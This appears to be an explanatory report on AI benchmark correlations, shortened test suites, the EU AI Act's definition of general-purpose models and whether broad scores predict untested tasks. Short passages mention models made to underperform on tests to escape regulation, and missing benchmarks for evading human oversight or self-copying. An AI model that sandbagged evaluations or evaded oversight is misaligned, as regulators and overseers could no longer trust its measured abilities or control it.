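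Both analyses have missing scores, since most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. The component analysis estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This is reasonable, but it could make benchmarks look more alike than they are, because it treats models that are similar on some tests as similar on others.

In an informal clustering of Epoch AI's data, the groups depended on how missing scores were handled. A first attempt replaced missing scores with averages, and the benchmarks grouped mostly by release date, because the same models had been tested on benchmarks of the same age. A second attempt compared two benchmarks only on models that had scores for both, and kept 27 of the 50 benchmarks. It grouped chess puzzles with software repair and professional assignments, and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken with science questions and competition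 mathematics. Perhaps chess and software repair both require thinking several steps ahead. The grouping could also be chance, because each pair of benchmarks shared so few models, and the groups changed somewhat with the clustering method.

A low correlation can also mislead, because luck strongly affects scores on a short test. A model may score differently on a second version with new questions. If scores on two versions of the same test correlate at only 0.7, two equally noisy tests of exactly the same ability would also correlate at about 0.7, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that they measure partly different things.

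### Using fewer tests

When scores on a benchmark's tests are correlated, evaluators can use fewer tests. Training one method on all 57 Atari games can take over 10,000 hours on a graphics processor, so *Atari-5* looks for a small set of games that predicts the usual overall result, the median human-normalised score. It uses data from 62 learning methods with published scores on at least 40 games. It tries every eligible set of five games and keeps the one whose weighted scores best predict the median.

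| Games used | Typical error in the predicted median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27% |
| Battle Zone, Name This Game and Phoenix | 14% |
| The above plus Double Dunk and Q\*bert (Atari-5) | 10% |
| The above plus five more (Atari-10) | 7% |
| Seven games from an influential early paper | 39% |

One well-chosen game predicted the median better than the seven games earlier researchers had picked by hand. The errors are relative, so a 10% error on a true median of 200% means an estimate of about 180% or 220%.

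The error was larger for four methods from a later paper, averaging 18.9%, and all four estimates were too low. Scoring each method relative to the best of the four reduced the average error to 6.7%, and only two methods swapped places in the ranking. Atari-5 is therefore better for comparing methods under the same conditions than for estimating exact scores.

The five games also predict the median better than they predict scores on individual games. They explain 71.5% of the variation in scores across the whole set, and ten games explain 80%. Much of the unexplained variation is in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, which *Atari-5* recommends testing separately. Scores on Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end, were negatively correlated with scores on several other games. Skiing is probably the most distinct task in the suite by this measure, so it is of little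 use for predicting the median.

No small set of games can detect every improvement. If a new method improves on only one game, and that game isn't in the set, the method's score on the set stays the same. *Atari-5* gives a short proof of this for any benchmark.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did something similar with single questions. They cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated models' full scores with an average error of about two percentage points. In one test, the error was under four points for 98 of 99 models. Choosing 100 questions at random would give an average error of nearly four points for a model that gets 70% right.

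Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the method uses an item response model, but it applies the model to each question and allows for several abilities. It groups questions that are similar in difficulty and in the abilities they need, then takes one question from each group. A question that represents 420 of the 14,000 gets a weight of 3%. The method then adjusts the total using the model's predicted results on the questions it left out.

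Maia Polo and colleagues also tested a simpler way of choosing questions, which grouped those that the same past models had tended to get right or wrong. It did noticeably worse on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance or code, because these models had unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. The item response method did only slightly worse on them.

A two-point error is small enough for tracking a model's progress during training but too large for ranking leading models that are a point apart. The short version also has fewer than two questions per subject across MMLU's 57 subjects, so it can replace MMLU for estimating the overall score but not for measuring performance in a particular subject.

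### Distinctions that appear later

Both shortcuts depend on patterns among past systems. Those patterns can hide a real difference between tasks, most often because models improve at nearly everything over time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which helps explain some of the high correlations it found.

Two tests can rank models almost identically overall and still rank two current models in opposite orders. For example, there might be twelve models, two from each of six generations, with each generation beating the previous one on both tests. If, within each generation, the model that is better on the first test is always worse on the second, the rank correlation across all twelve is still 0.96.

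In the four-test example, the same effect could raise the correlations between mathematics and vision from 0.3 to 0.8 if the models came from many different years. The eigenvalues would then be 3.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number of dimensions would fall from 2.0 to 1.3, even though the tests were the same. Comparing only models from the same year avoids this, but it leaves fewer models, which makes each correlation less certain.

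A distinction between two tasks can also stay hidden because no system can do one of them. Many methods in the Atari data scored no better than random play on the games with rare rewards, so those games showed little about how the methods differed until some could play them. Agent57 and MuZero, for example, have similar medians but very different results on the hardest games.

Developers' choices are a third reason. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the single large component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of task, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores.

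Whether two tasks are distinct depends on which of these worlds we are in. In the deep world, a good mathematics score would be evidence of ability at office work. In the contingent world, it would be evidence only while developers kept training for both, and a new model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

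One way to find out how closely models' abilities are connected would be to test them on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, and see whether the results follow the general pattern. Epoch AI points out that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. It also suspects that tests on which leading models do badly get more attention, so a few famous failures could make abilities look less connected than they are.

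Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have close MMMU scores but differ widely in how well they read clocks. Before ClockBench, a designer could reasonably have left clock reading out of a vision suite that already included MMMU, and the suite would have missed this gap.

Dropping a correlated test to save money makes sense when comparing similar models, but not when testing whether a system can do the task. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, and recommend updating the chosen questions with results from newer models. That requires continuing to run the full benchmark on at least some new models, especially those built or trained in a new way.

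## How does EU law use the idea of distinct tasks?

The EU's AI Act makes legal duties depend on whether tasks are distinct. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of systems by other developers. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the Act gives companies no specific criteria for checking whether their model qualifies.

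The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists several duties for a company that puts such a model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties. Companies have further duties for the most capable models, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. According to the FAQ, the Commission would enforce all these duties from 2 August 2026, including through fines.

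### Four approaches from 2023

An earlier draft of the Act, from December 2022, defined general-purpose AI systems as those the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, question answering and translation. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, objected that this could include even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey of EU start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and 13% weren't sure.

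Uuk and colleagues compared four approaches to deciding which systems are general-purpose.

| Approach | A system is general-purpose if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | It can do many distinct tasks | Someone has to write the list and set a cut-off |
| Performance | It does distinct tasks well | Someone has to choose benchmarks and a pass mark |
| Adaptability | It can easily learn new tasks | Some general systems can't do this for every kind of task |
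| Emergence | It gains abilities with scale that smaller versions lack | A system without such abilities may still be general |

Uuk and colleagues want any count of tasks to consider performance, because a count alone would include tasks that a system does badly. For example, a basic autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but not well.

A product built on an adaptable model can have abilities beyond its stated purpose. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, found prompts that let them use GPT-3's other abilities. A face recognition system can't be redirected like this, because it needs an image of a face and can recognise little else.

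Emergence is the least useful of the four as a legal test. Developers may not discover an ability until long after training, and in 2023 most of the evidence came from language models. Emergence also concerns how a system got its abilities, whereas the definition concerns what the system can do.

Uuk and colleagues propose that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches, although they think the approaches work best together. This makes the law harder to evade, but one badly chosen threshold could bring many narrow systems under it.

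### An official list of tasks

The quantity approach draws on a 2022 proposal by Moës for The Future Society, a policy organisation. Moës preferred to define a general-purpose system as one that scored above an unspecified percentage on an EU test suite for generality, run by a "European Benchmarking Institute". As a temporary alternative, Moës proposed an official EU list of tasks. A system would be general-purpose if people could reasonably foresee it doing a broad range of them, for example at least ten, without substantial modification.

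The EU had no such list, so Uuk and colleagues suggested four existing ones as alternatives.

| List | Size | Ten tasks as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET task statements | About 19,500 | 0.05% |
| O*NET intermediate work activities | About 300 | 3% |
| BIG-bench | 213 tasks | 5% |
| AI Index framework | Seven broad areas, with subcategories | More than the number of areas |

The first difficulty is that O*NET's task statements overlap. It has separate statements for "recommending" and "advising on" economic policies, which most people would consider one task. Counting statements could therefore make a narrow program look general. For example, a program that only marked students' work could match dozens of statements and pass a threshold of ten, but it might count as doing only one task on the list of intermediate activities.

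A more abstract list has less overlap but can undercount what a system does. The AI Index areas are vision, language, speech, reinforcement learning, hardware, environment and AI for science. With only seven areas, no system could reach a threshold of ten, and a chatbot that handles thousands of different requests might cover only one or two. Hardware and environment also aren't tasks. Uuk and colleagues want categories that are abstract enough to be meaningful but still easy to apply, which is reasonable but doesn't settle where to draw the lines. The count also depends on which kinds of task a list covers. BIG-bench was designed for language models, so a system that recognises images and controls robots might do none of its tasks.

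Someone would also have to keep the list current, because new products keep creating new tasks. Uuk and colleagues suggest that EU benchmarking authorities and experts could update it, or that a general rule for telling tasks apart could cover unlisted tasks. No such accepted rule exists, and the statistical methods for comparing tests need scores from many systems, which don't exist for a new task.

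Finally, developers could game the threshold. They normally want high benchmark scores, but here a low score could spare them legal duties. A developer whose model did eleven listed tasks might make it refuse two of them or fail a test. A secret test suite would prevent developers from training on the questions but wouldn't stop them from making a model underperform.

### The Commission's compute threshold

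The Commission decided against a precise list of tasks. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) explained that general-purpose models have too many potential uses for such a list. It also described benchmarks as "too immature" to provide reliable criteria. The final guidelines, from July 2025, give the same reason for not listing tasks and add in a footnote that the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future.

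The guidelines instead use training compute, the total number of calculations that a developer's computers perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model should normally count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP;
- it can generate language (as text or speech), or generate images or video from text.

The threshold is an attempt to make another part of the Act precise. Recital 98 says that a model with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should count as general if its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". The recital doesn't say how much that is. Training compute combines the two quantities. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, use a standard approximation:

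training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, while one with 405 billion parameters reaches it after about 41 billion tokens.

The April draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, ten times lower. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the small models behind the earlier figure were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The threshold therefore reflects how developers typically train models of a certain size, rather than the point at which models begin to do many tasks.

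In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets the criterion isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that can do a wide range of tasks counts as general-purpose even if it misses the criterion.

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
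| Only transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Only plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Generates text but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |

Because of the exceptions, someone still has to judge whether a model's tasks are many or few, which the threshold was meant to avoid. That judgment is easy for transcription but harder for programming. The April draft gave the example of a model trained only on code, which might escape the rules because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit that example and state that "text" includes code. A programmer could reasonably argue that fixing bugs, designing databases and writing tests are distinct tasks, and many benchmark designers treat them that way.

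The guidelines also treat language, vision and reinforcement learning differently. The Commission gives priority to language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other type of output offers such a wide range of capabilities. A vision model that only draws boxes around objects or labels pixels doesn't meet the criterion, however many kinds of image it handles. Neither does a system that plays dozens of games or controls several kinds of robot but can't produce language, images or video. Such a system could still qualify as an exception, but the chess example suggests that the Commission would be hard to persuade that playing many games amounts to a wide range of tasks.

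In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) criticise rules for general-purpose models and recommend regulating uses instead. They argue that regulators favour compute and model size because these are easy to measure, but that both are often poor proxies for harm. The same model can write children's stories and draft legal documents, which carry different risks. This is a strong argument against using a compute threshold to identify harmful models, but a weaker one against the duty to document a model, because a company building a legal tool needs to know the model's limits before it can follow any rules on legal tools.

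The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its FAQ gives the same 10^23 figure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify its implementation, so developers need to check the current text as well as the guidelines.

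### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues' framework replaces a list of tasks with a short list of abilities. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which released it in October 2025 as one of six outside studies (European Commission, 2025). It doesn't represent the Commission's position.

They start with the 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues used to link jobs to benchmarks, and keep the four they consider most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They acknowledge that other selections would be defensible. The ten they drop include vision, navigation and physical interaction. A model needs to show each ability in only one format, so one that reasons well in text but badly about pictures still counts as competent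 at reasoning.

An evaluator would first exclude any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The evaluator would then give the rest tests rated on ADeLe's demand levels and combine each model's four ability scores into one measure of generality.

Burden and colleagues also want each level to reflect how many people can answer its questions, with one person in ten able to answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question, and so on. At level 5, an evaluator might have to test 100,000 people to find one who succeeds. Burden and colleagues suggest estimating the highest levels from results at lower ones, or recruiting experts.

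They set no threshold but tried several on 15 models, using ADeLe's existing levels. The table applies three thresholds to the average scores of five of those models.

| Model | Average ability | At least 3.5 | At least 4.0 | At least 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
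| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the 15 models qualify at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o's average in their results falls just short of it. Llama-3.1-405B also misses 4.0, although a model of its size would pass the Commission's compute threshold after a small fraction of normal training. The four abilities seem to measure how well a model handles difficult questions more than how many kinds of task it can do. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, could translate, summarise and write code, but it fails at every threshold in the table.

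Requiring a model to pass on every ability would exclude models with a single weak spot, so Burden and colleagues suggest that three out of four might be enough. They also point out that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator can count a few broad domains or many specific problems and get the same result, as long as it adjusts the number required. Finding the one correct list of distinct tasks is therefore less important, but the regulator still has to justify the number it requires.

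Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* concerns the most capable models, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It proposes combining results on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval into one score, using principal component analysis to set the weights. A regulator would compare a model's score with that of a reference model. These four benchmarks consist of written questions or short programming problems, so progress in vision or robot control would barely affect the score. Artificial Analysis has already dropped MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond from its main index.

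### Benchmarks and the code of practice

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which includes measures for assessing systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to match questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the code associates with those risks. Most of the relevant questions concerned a few tendencies, above all making up facts. The benchmarks had no questions about some of the most serious capabilities, such as evading human oversight or a model copying itself.

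The gap exists partly because some capabilities need a different type of test. A written question can show whether a model invents a citation, but testing whether it can copy itself to another computer requires an agent test in a controlled environment. Developers and outside evaluators do run such tests, so a capability missing from popular question sets isn't necessarily untested. But a company that relied only on those question sets could report scores on thousands of questions without examining the risks that the strictest rules are meant to address.

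## What does a high score on a broad list say about untested tasks?

The EU's definition requires a model to be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks, but people who buy or regulate a model mostly want to know how it will do on untested tasks. Good scores on many tasks are some evidence about the rest, though the strength of that evidence depends on why the model did well.

### The museum of everything

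Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to show everything in the whole wide world, and its rooms include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but when Grover opens a door labelled "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't represent "language understanding" for much the same reasons that the museum can't contain everything, and that adding more tasks wouldn't help.

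A high score on a broad benchmark may not carry over to untested tasks, partly because a dataset reflects where its data came from. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the US and only about 1% each from China and India. One study found that ImageNet would have looked very different if its makers had searched the web in Hindi instead of English, even for everyday things such as spices. A system that learned what spices look like from jars on a supermarket shelf might not recognise them in an open sack at a market.

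Another reason is that knowledge of the world is open-ended. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, so a system that handles negation in one text can probably handle it in another. GLUE and SuperGLUE test both kinds of knowledge together, so a high score doesn't show which the system has, and only knowledge of the language is likely to carry over to a new subject.

Raji and colleagues also quote Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but identifying wild mushrooms to eat may require 99% or more. The average of the two scores gives little indication of whether a system is good enough at either task, let alone a third.

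The finite size of a test can't be the whole problem, because tests of people are finite too. A driving examiner watches a learner on a few roads for less than an hour, and a learner who passes may then drive on any road. This works tolerably well because people have long experience of how driving skill carries over from one road to another. They have much less experience of this kind with AI models, and it includes surprises, such as models that can interpret university-level diagrams but can't read a clock. The stronger part of the argument is therefore about how designers choose tasks and how little anyone knows about what carries over.

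### Two hypotheses that fit the same scores

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the argument more precise with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" disagree only about emeralds not examined before that date, so past observations alone can't show which one to extend.

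A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may depend on familiar formats, short tasks or questions close to its training data. The second explanation is like the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue" (green if first observed before some future date, and blue otherwise), except that it is often plausible. Reynolds uses "projectibility" for the question of whether a particular extension from tested to untested cases is justified.

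One such narrow hypothesis comes from what benchmarks have in common. According to Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks*, classic benchmarks are text-only, easy to grade and quick to complete, with questions on which human experts do better than models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that in much real work, by contrast, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

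Suppose a model scores 90% in each of 20 subjects, including law, and every question comes with the text needed to answer it. A law firm wants the model to research employment cases, which requires it to find the current law itself.

| Test | If the model is broadly capable | If it depends on supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 subjects, text supplied | 90% | 90% |
| 20 more subjects, text supplied | 90% | 90% |
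| Legal research, no text supplied | 90% | 30% |

An evaluator who first thinks a model is equally likely to be broadly capable or to depend on supplied text should still think so after testing it on 40 subjects, because both hypotheses predict the same scores. Ten research tasks would be much more informative. Each success is three times as likely if the model is broadly capable (0.9 / 0.3), and each failure is seven times as likely if it depends on supplied text (0.7 / 0.1). If the model succeeds at four tasks and fails at six, the odds are 7⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1,450 to 1, that it depends on supplied text. If it succeeds at eight and fails at two, the odds are 3⁸ / 7², or about 134 to 1, that it is broadly capable.

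Real disputes involve more than two hypotheses, and a test that distinguishes between one pair may not distinguish between another. A model could be good at finding legal cases and still miss that a later ruling had overturned one of them.

Even "employment law" may be too broad a category. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example in which a firm tests a legal assistant on 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. After lawyers review the memos, serious defects remain in one of the termination memos and 18 of the notice memos. The firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3%, so it can use the assistant for termination clauses but not for notice periods. It bases this decision on its own sample instead of the model's benchmark score.

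Something similar has happened with real products. Reynolds cites an evaluation of legal research tools whose makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations, or as avoiding them by relying on trusted sources. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The makers had inferred how accurate the answers would be from how they had built the tools.

### What benchmark makers check

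In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords. GPT-4o mini screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts reviewed the papers that remained.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
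|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures what it claims | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chooses at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Takes items only from datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

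The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose designers only suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. Comparing a benchmark with a more realistic setting comes closer to the evidence needed to infer performance on untested tasks, but fewer than a third of the benchmarks include such a comparison.

Bean and colleagues show how taking questions from a convenient source can distort a test. AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it does on similar problems with large numbers, where language models struggle. Exam questions differ from the work in a job much more than these two kinds of problem differ from each other.

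The percentages are approximate. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the review provides little evidence about newer agent benchmarks.

### Why random choice matters

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its average performance over a whole population of tasks. If evaluators draw a list of *n* tasks independently and at random from that population, the error in their estimate of generality falls by a factor of √*n* compared with using one task.

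Suppose a model's scores on different tasks typically differ from its average by 20 points. With four random tasks, the typical error in the estimated average is 20 / √4 = 10 points. With 100 tasks, it is 2 points. Asking more questions about the same four tasks would barely help, because the error comes mainly from which tasks the evaluators happened to draw. (One of the formulas in the paper has the error falling just as fast with more questions per task, but an earlier step in the proof keeps a separate term that depends only on the number of tasks.)

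A high score on a broad list supports claims about untested tasks if the tested ones are a random sample of the same population. The Atari games that Bellemare and colleagues drew at random come close to meeting this condition, but few suites are built in a similar way. If designers choose tasks because they are easy to grade, a longer list gives a more precise estimate only of performance on easily graded tasks.

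Dhar and colleagues also point out that two very different systems can have the same average score. One may fail only the hardest tasks, while the other fails some trivial ones. The first system will probably succeed on an untested easy task, but the second may not.

### ARC-AGI and Arena

Dhar and colleagues' main evidence against relying on tests of intelligence is a comparison of models' results on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their results on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The patterns were clearly different, and a model that did better on the puzzles was not necessarily better on LMArena. The patterns also differed from those on three benchmarks for more specific tasks, including answering science questions and extracting information from text.

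The paper shows this in charts and gives no correlation coefficient in the text, so it is hard to tell how weak the relationship is. Some reversals are normal even between tests that agree fairly well. Epoch AI's comparison of 17 benchmarks, for example, found a median rank correlation of 0.73. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two models would swap places between two tests with that correlation about 23% of the time.

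LMArena is also a questionable measure of ability, since its votes partly reflect the length and style of the answers. When its ranking differs from ARC-AGI's, either could be the worse guide to practical ability. The comparison is reasonable evidence that neither result can substitute for the other, but it doesn't show that a broad average over many tests would predict performance on untested tasks equally badly.

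### The case for a common factor

The same 77% is also the best reason to take broad scores seriously. If benchmarks were unrelated, knowing which of two models did better on one test would give only a 50% chance of guessing which did better on another. A buyer with no results on the task at hand should therefore prefer the model with the higher overall score. ADeLe's ratings also predicted success on benchmarks they had not been fitted to, which shows that performance on different tests is related.

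*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* supports this view with data from a public leaderboard of open models. Its method estimates a small number of abilities from some tests, separates them from model size, and uses them to predict results on held-out tests. It predicted these results more accurately than an existing method that doesn't separate out size. The paper also found that a standard factor analysis produces one dominant factor, which seems to be largely a stand-in for size. That factor is still useful for prediction, because a larger model will probably do better on the next task too, but it is little help in choosing between two models of about the same size.

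A common factor is also better at predicting which model will do best than how well it will do. Two tests can rank ten models identically even if the best score is 95% on one test and 5% on the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't predict a score on a task that no model has tried, because it has no difficulty estimate for that task.

The factor may not be stable either. Reynolds reports Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but 64% once reasoning models arrived. The effective number of dimensions, calculated as for the four invented tests above, rose from about 1.2 to about 1.9. Krakauer notes that four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second factor, but the change is large enough that it is risky to assume an old pattern will hold for new models.

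Correlations between tests can also mislead about behaviour outside them. In another study that Reynolds cites, language models took questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people. The scores correlated with each other roughly as theories about people predict. However, the models' ranking by questionnaire score didn't match their ranking by behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These questionnaires measure attitudes rather than abilities, so the result isn't direct evidence about MMLU or coding tests, but it shows that agreement among tests can't replace comparing scores with the behaviour people care about.

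### Experiments that could separate the views

The most direct way to test whether a high score carries over to untested tasks is to choose tasks in advance, keep them hidden, and record predictions before running any model. An evaluator could draw work activities at random from a published list and have people write tasks for them. Anyone who trusts a general index would use it to predict each model's score. If the predictions are as accurate on long, open-ended tasks as on short ones, that would be strong evidence for a general ability. If models fall further below the predictions as tasks become less like ordinary benchmark questions, a narrower ability is a more likely explanation.

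Epoch AI has partly tested this with a set of puzzles from a game it doesn't name. Models have improved at the puzzles, although their developers probably didn't train them on that game. This is evidence against the hypothesis that models improve only at tasks their developers train them for. But the puzzles, like chess puzzles, are short and easy to check, and the improvement may depend on that.

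Another approach is to change only one suspected condition. In MirrorCode, a model must rebuild a large piece of software from scratch, and Epoch AI reports that models do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in those with a lot. The law firm could give a model the same questions with and without the relevant cases attached. Any difference in its scores would show how much it relies on someone else finding the cases.

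An average score can hide larger changes on individual questions. Reynolds cites a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The median change in the overall score was less than one percentage point, but the typical change on individual questions was nearly seven points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A stable average is therefore no reason to expect equally stable results on one kind of question.

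Reynolds also argues that evaluators should hold out whatever their claim is about. Holding out random questions isn't enough if the remaining questions come from the same templates.

| Claim | What to hold out or sample |
|---|---|
| The model can answer more questions of this kind | Whole templates or groups of questions |
| It can do a professional task | Real tasks, chosen by a written rule |
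| Irrelevant material won't mislead it | A type of distraction not used in development |
| The result applies to another model | A different model, not more answers from the same one |
| The result will still hold in six months | A later period |

To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects in its legal memos, a firm would need to test several models on the same requests. With only one model, the benchmark score is the same for every memo, so even four hundred memos can't show whether the score predicts which ones are good or bad.

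Results from real use can help too, but they are hard to interpret. In the newsletter post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. He says the gap is growing. This fits the hypothesis that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. But people may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Testing old and new models on the same sample of real tasks would separate the two explanations.

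Epoch AI considers it unclear how well models' abilities carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check. These tasks are also the hardest to use in a hidden test, because graders disagree and long projects are expensive to run. The cheapest experiments will therefore tend to leave open the most important disagreement, which is about how well abilities carry over to these tasks.

Even a well-designed hidden test measures a model at one moment. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has a model play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly to see whether it improves with experience. Models play reasonably well at first but have so far shown little or no improvement. If later models learn from repeated attempts, they may become able to do tasks they failed in tests before release, including dangerous ones.
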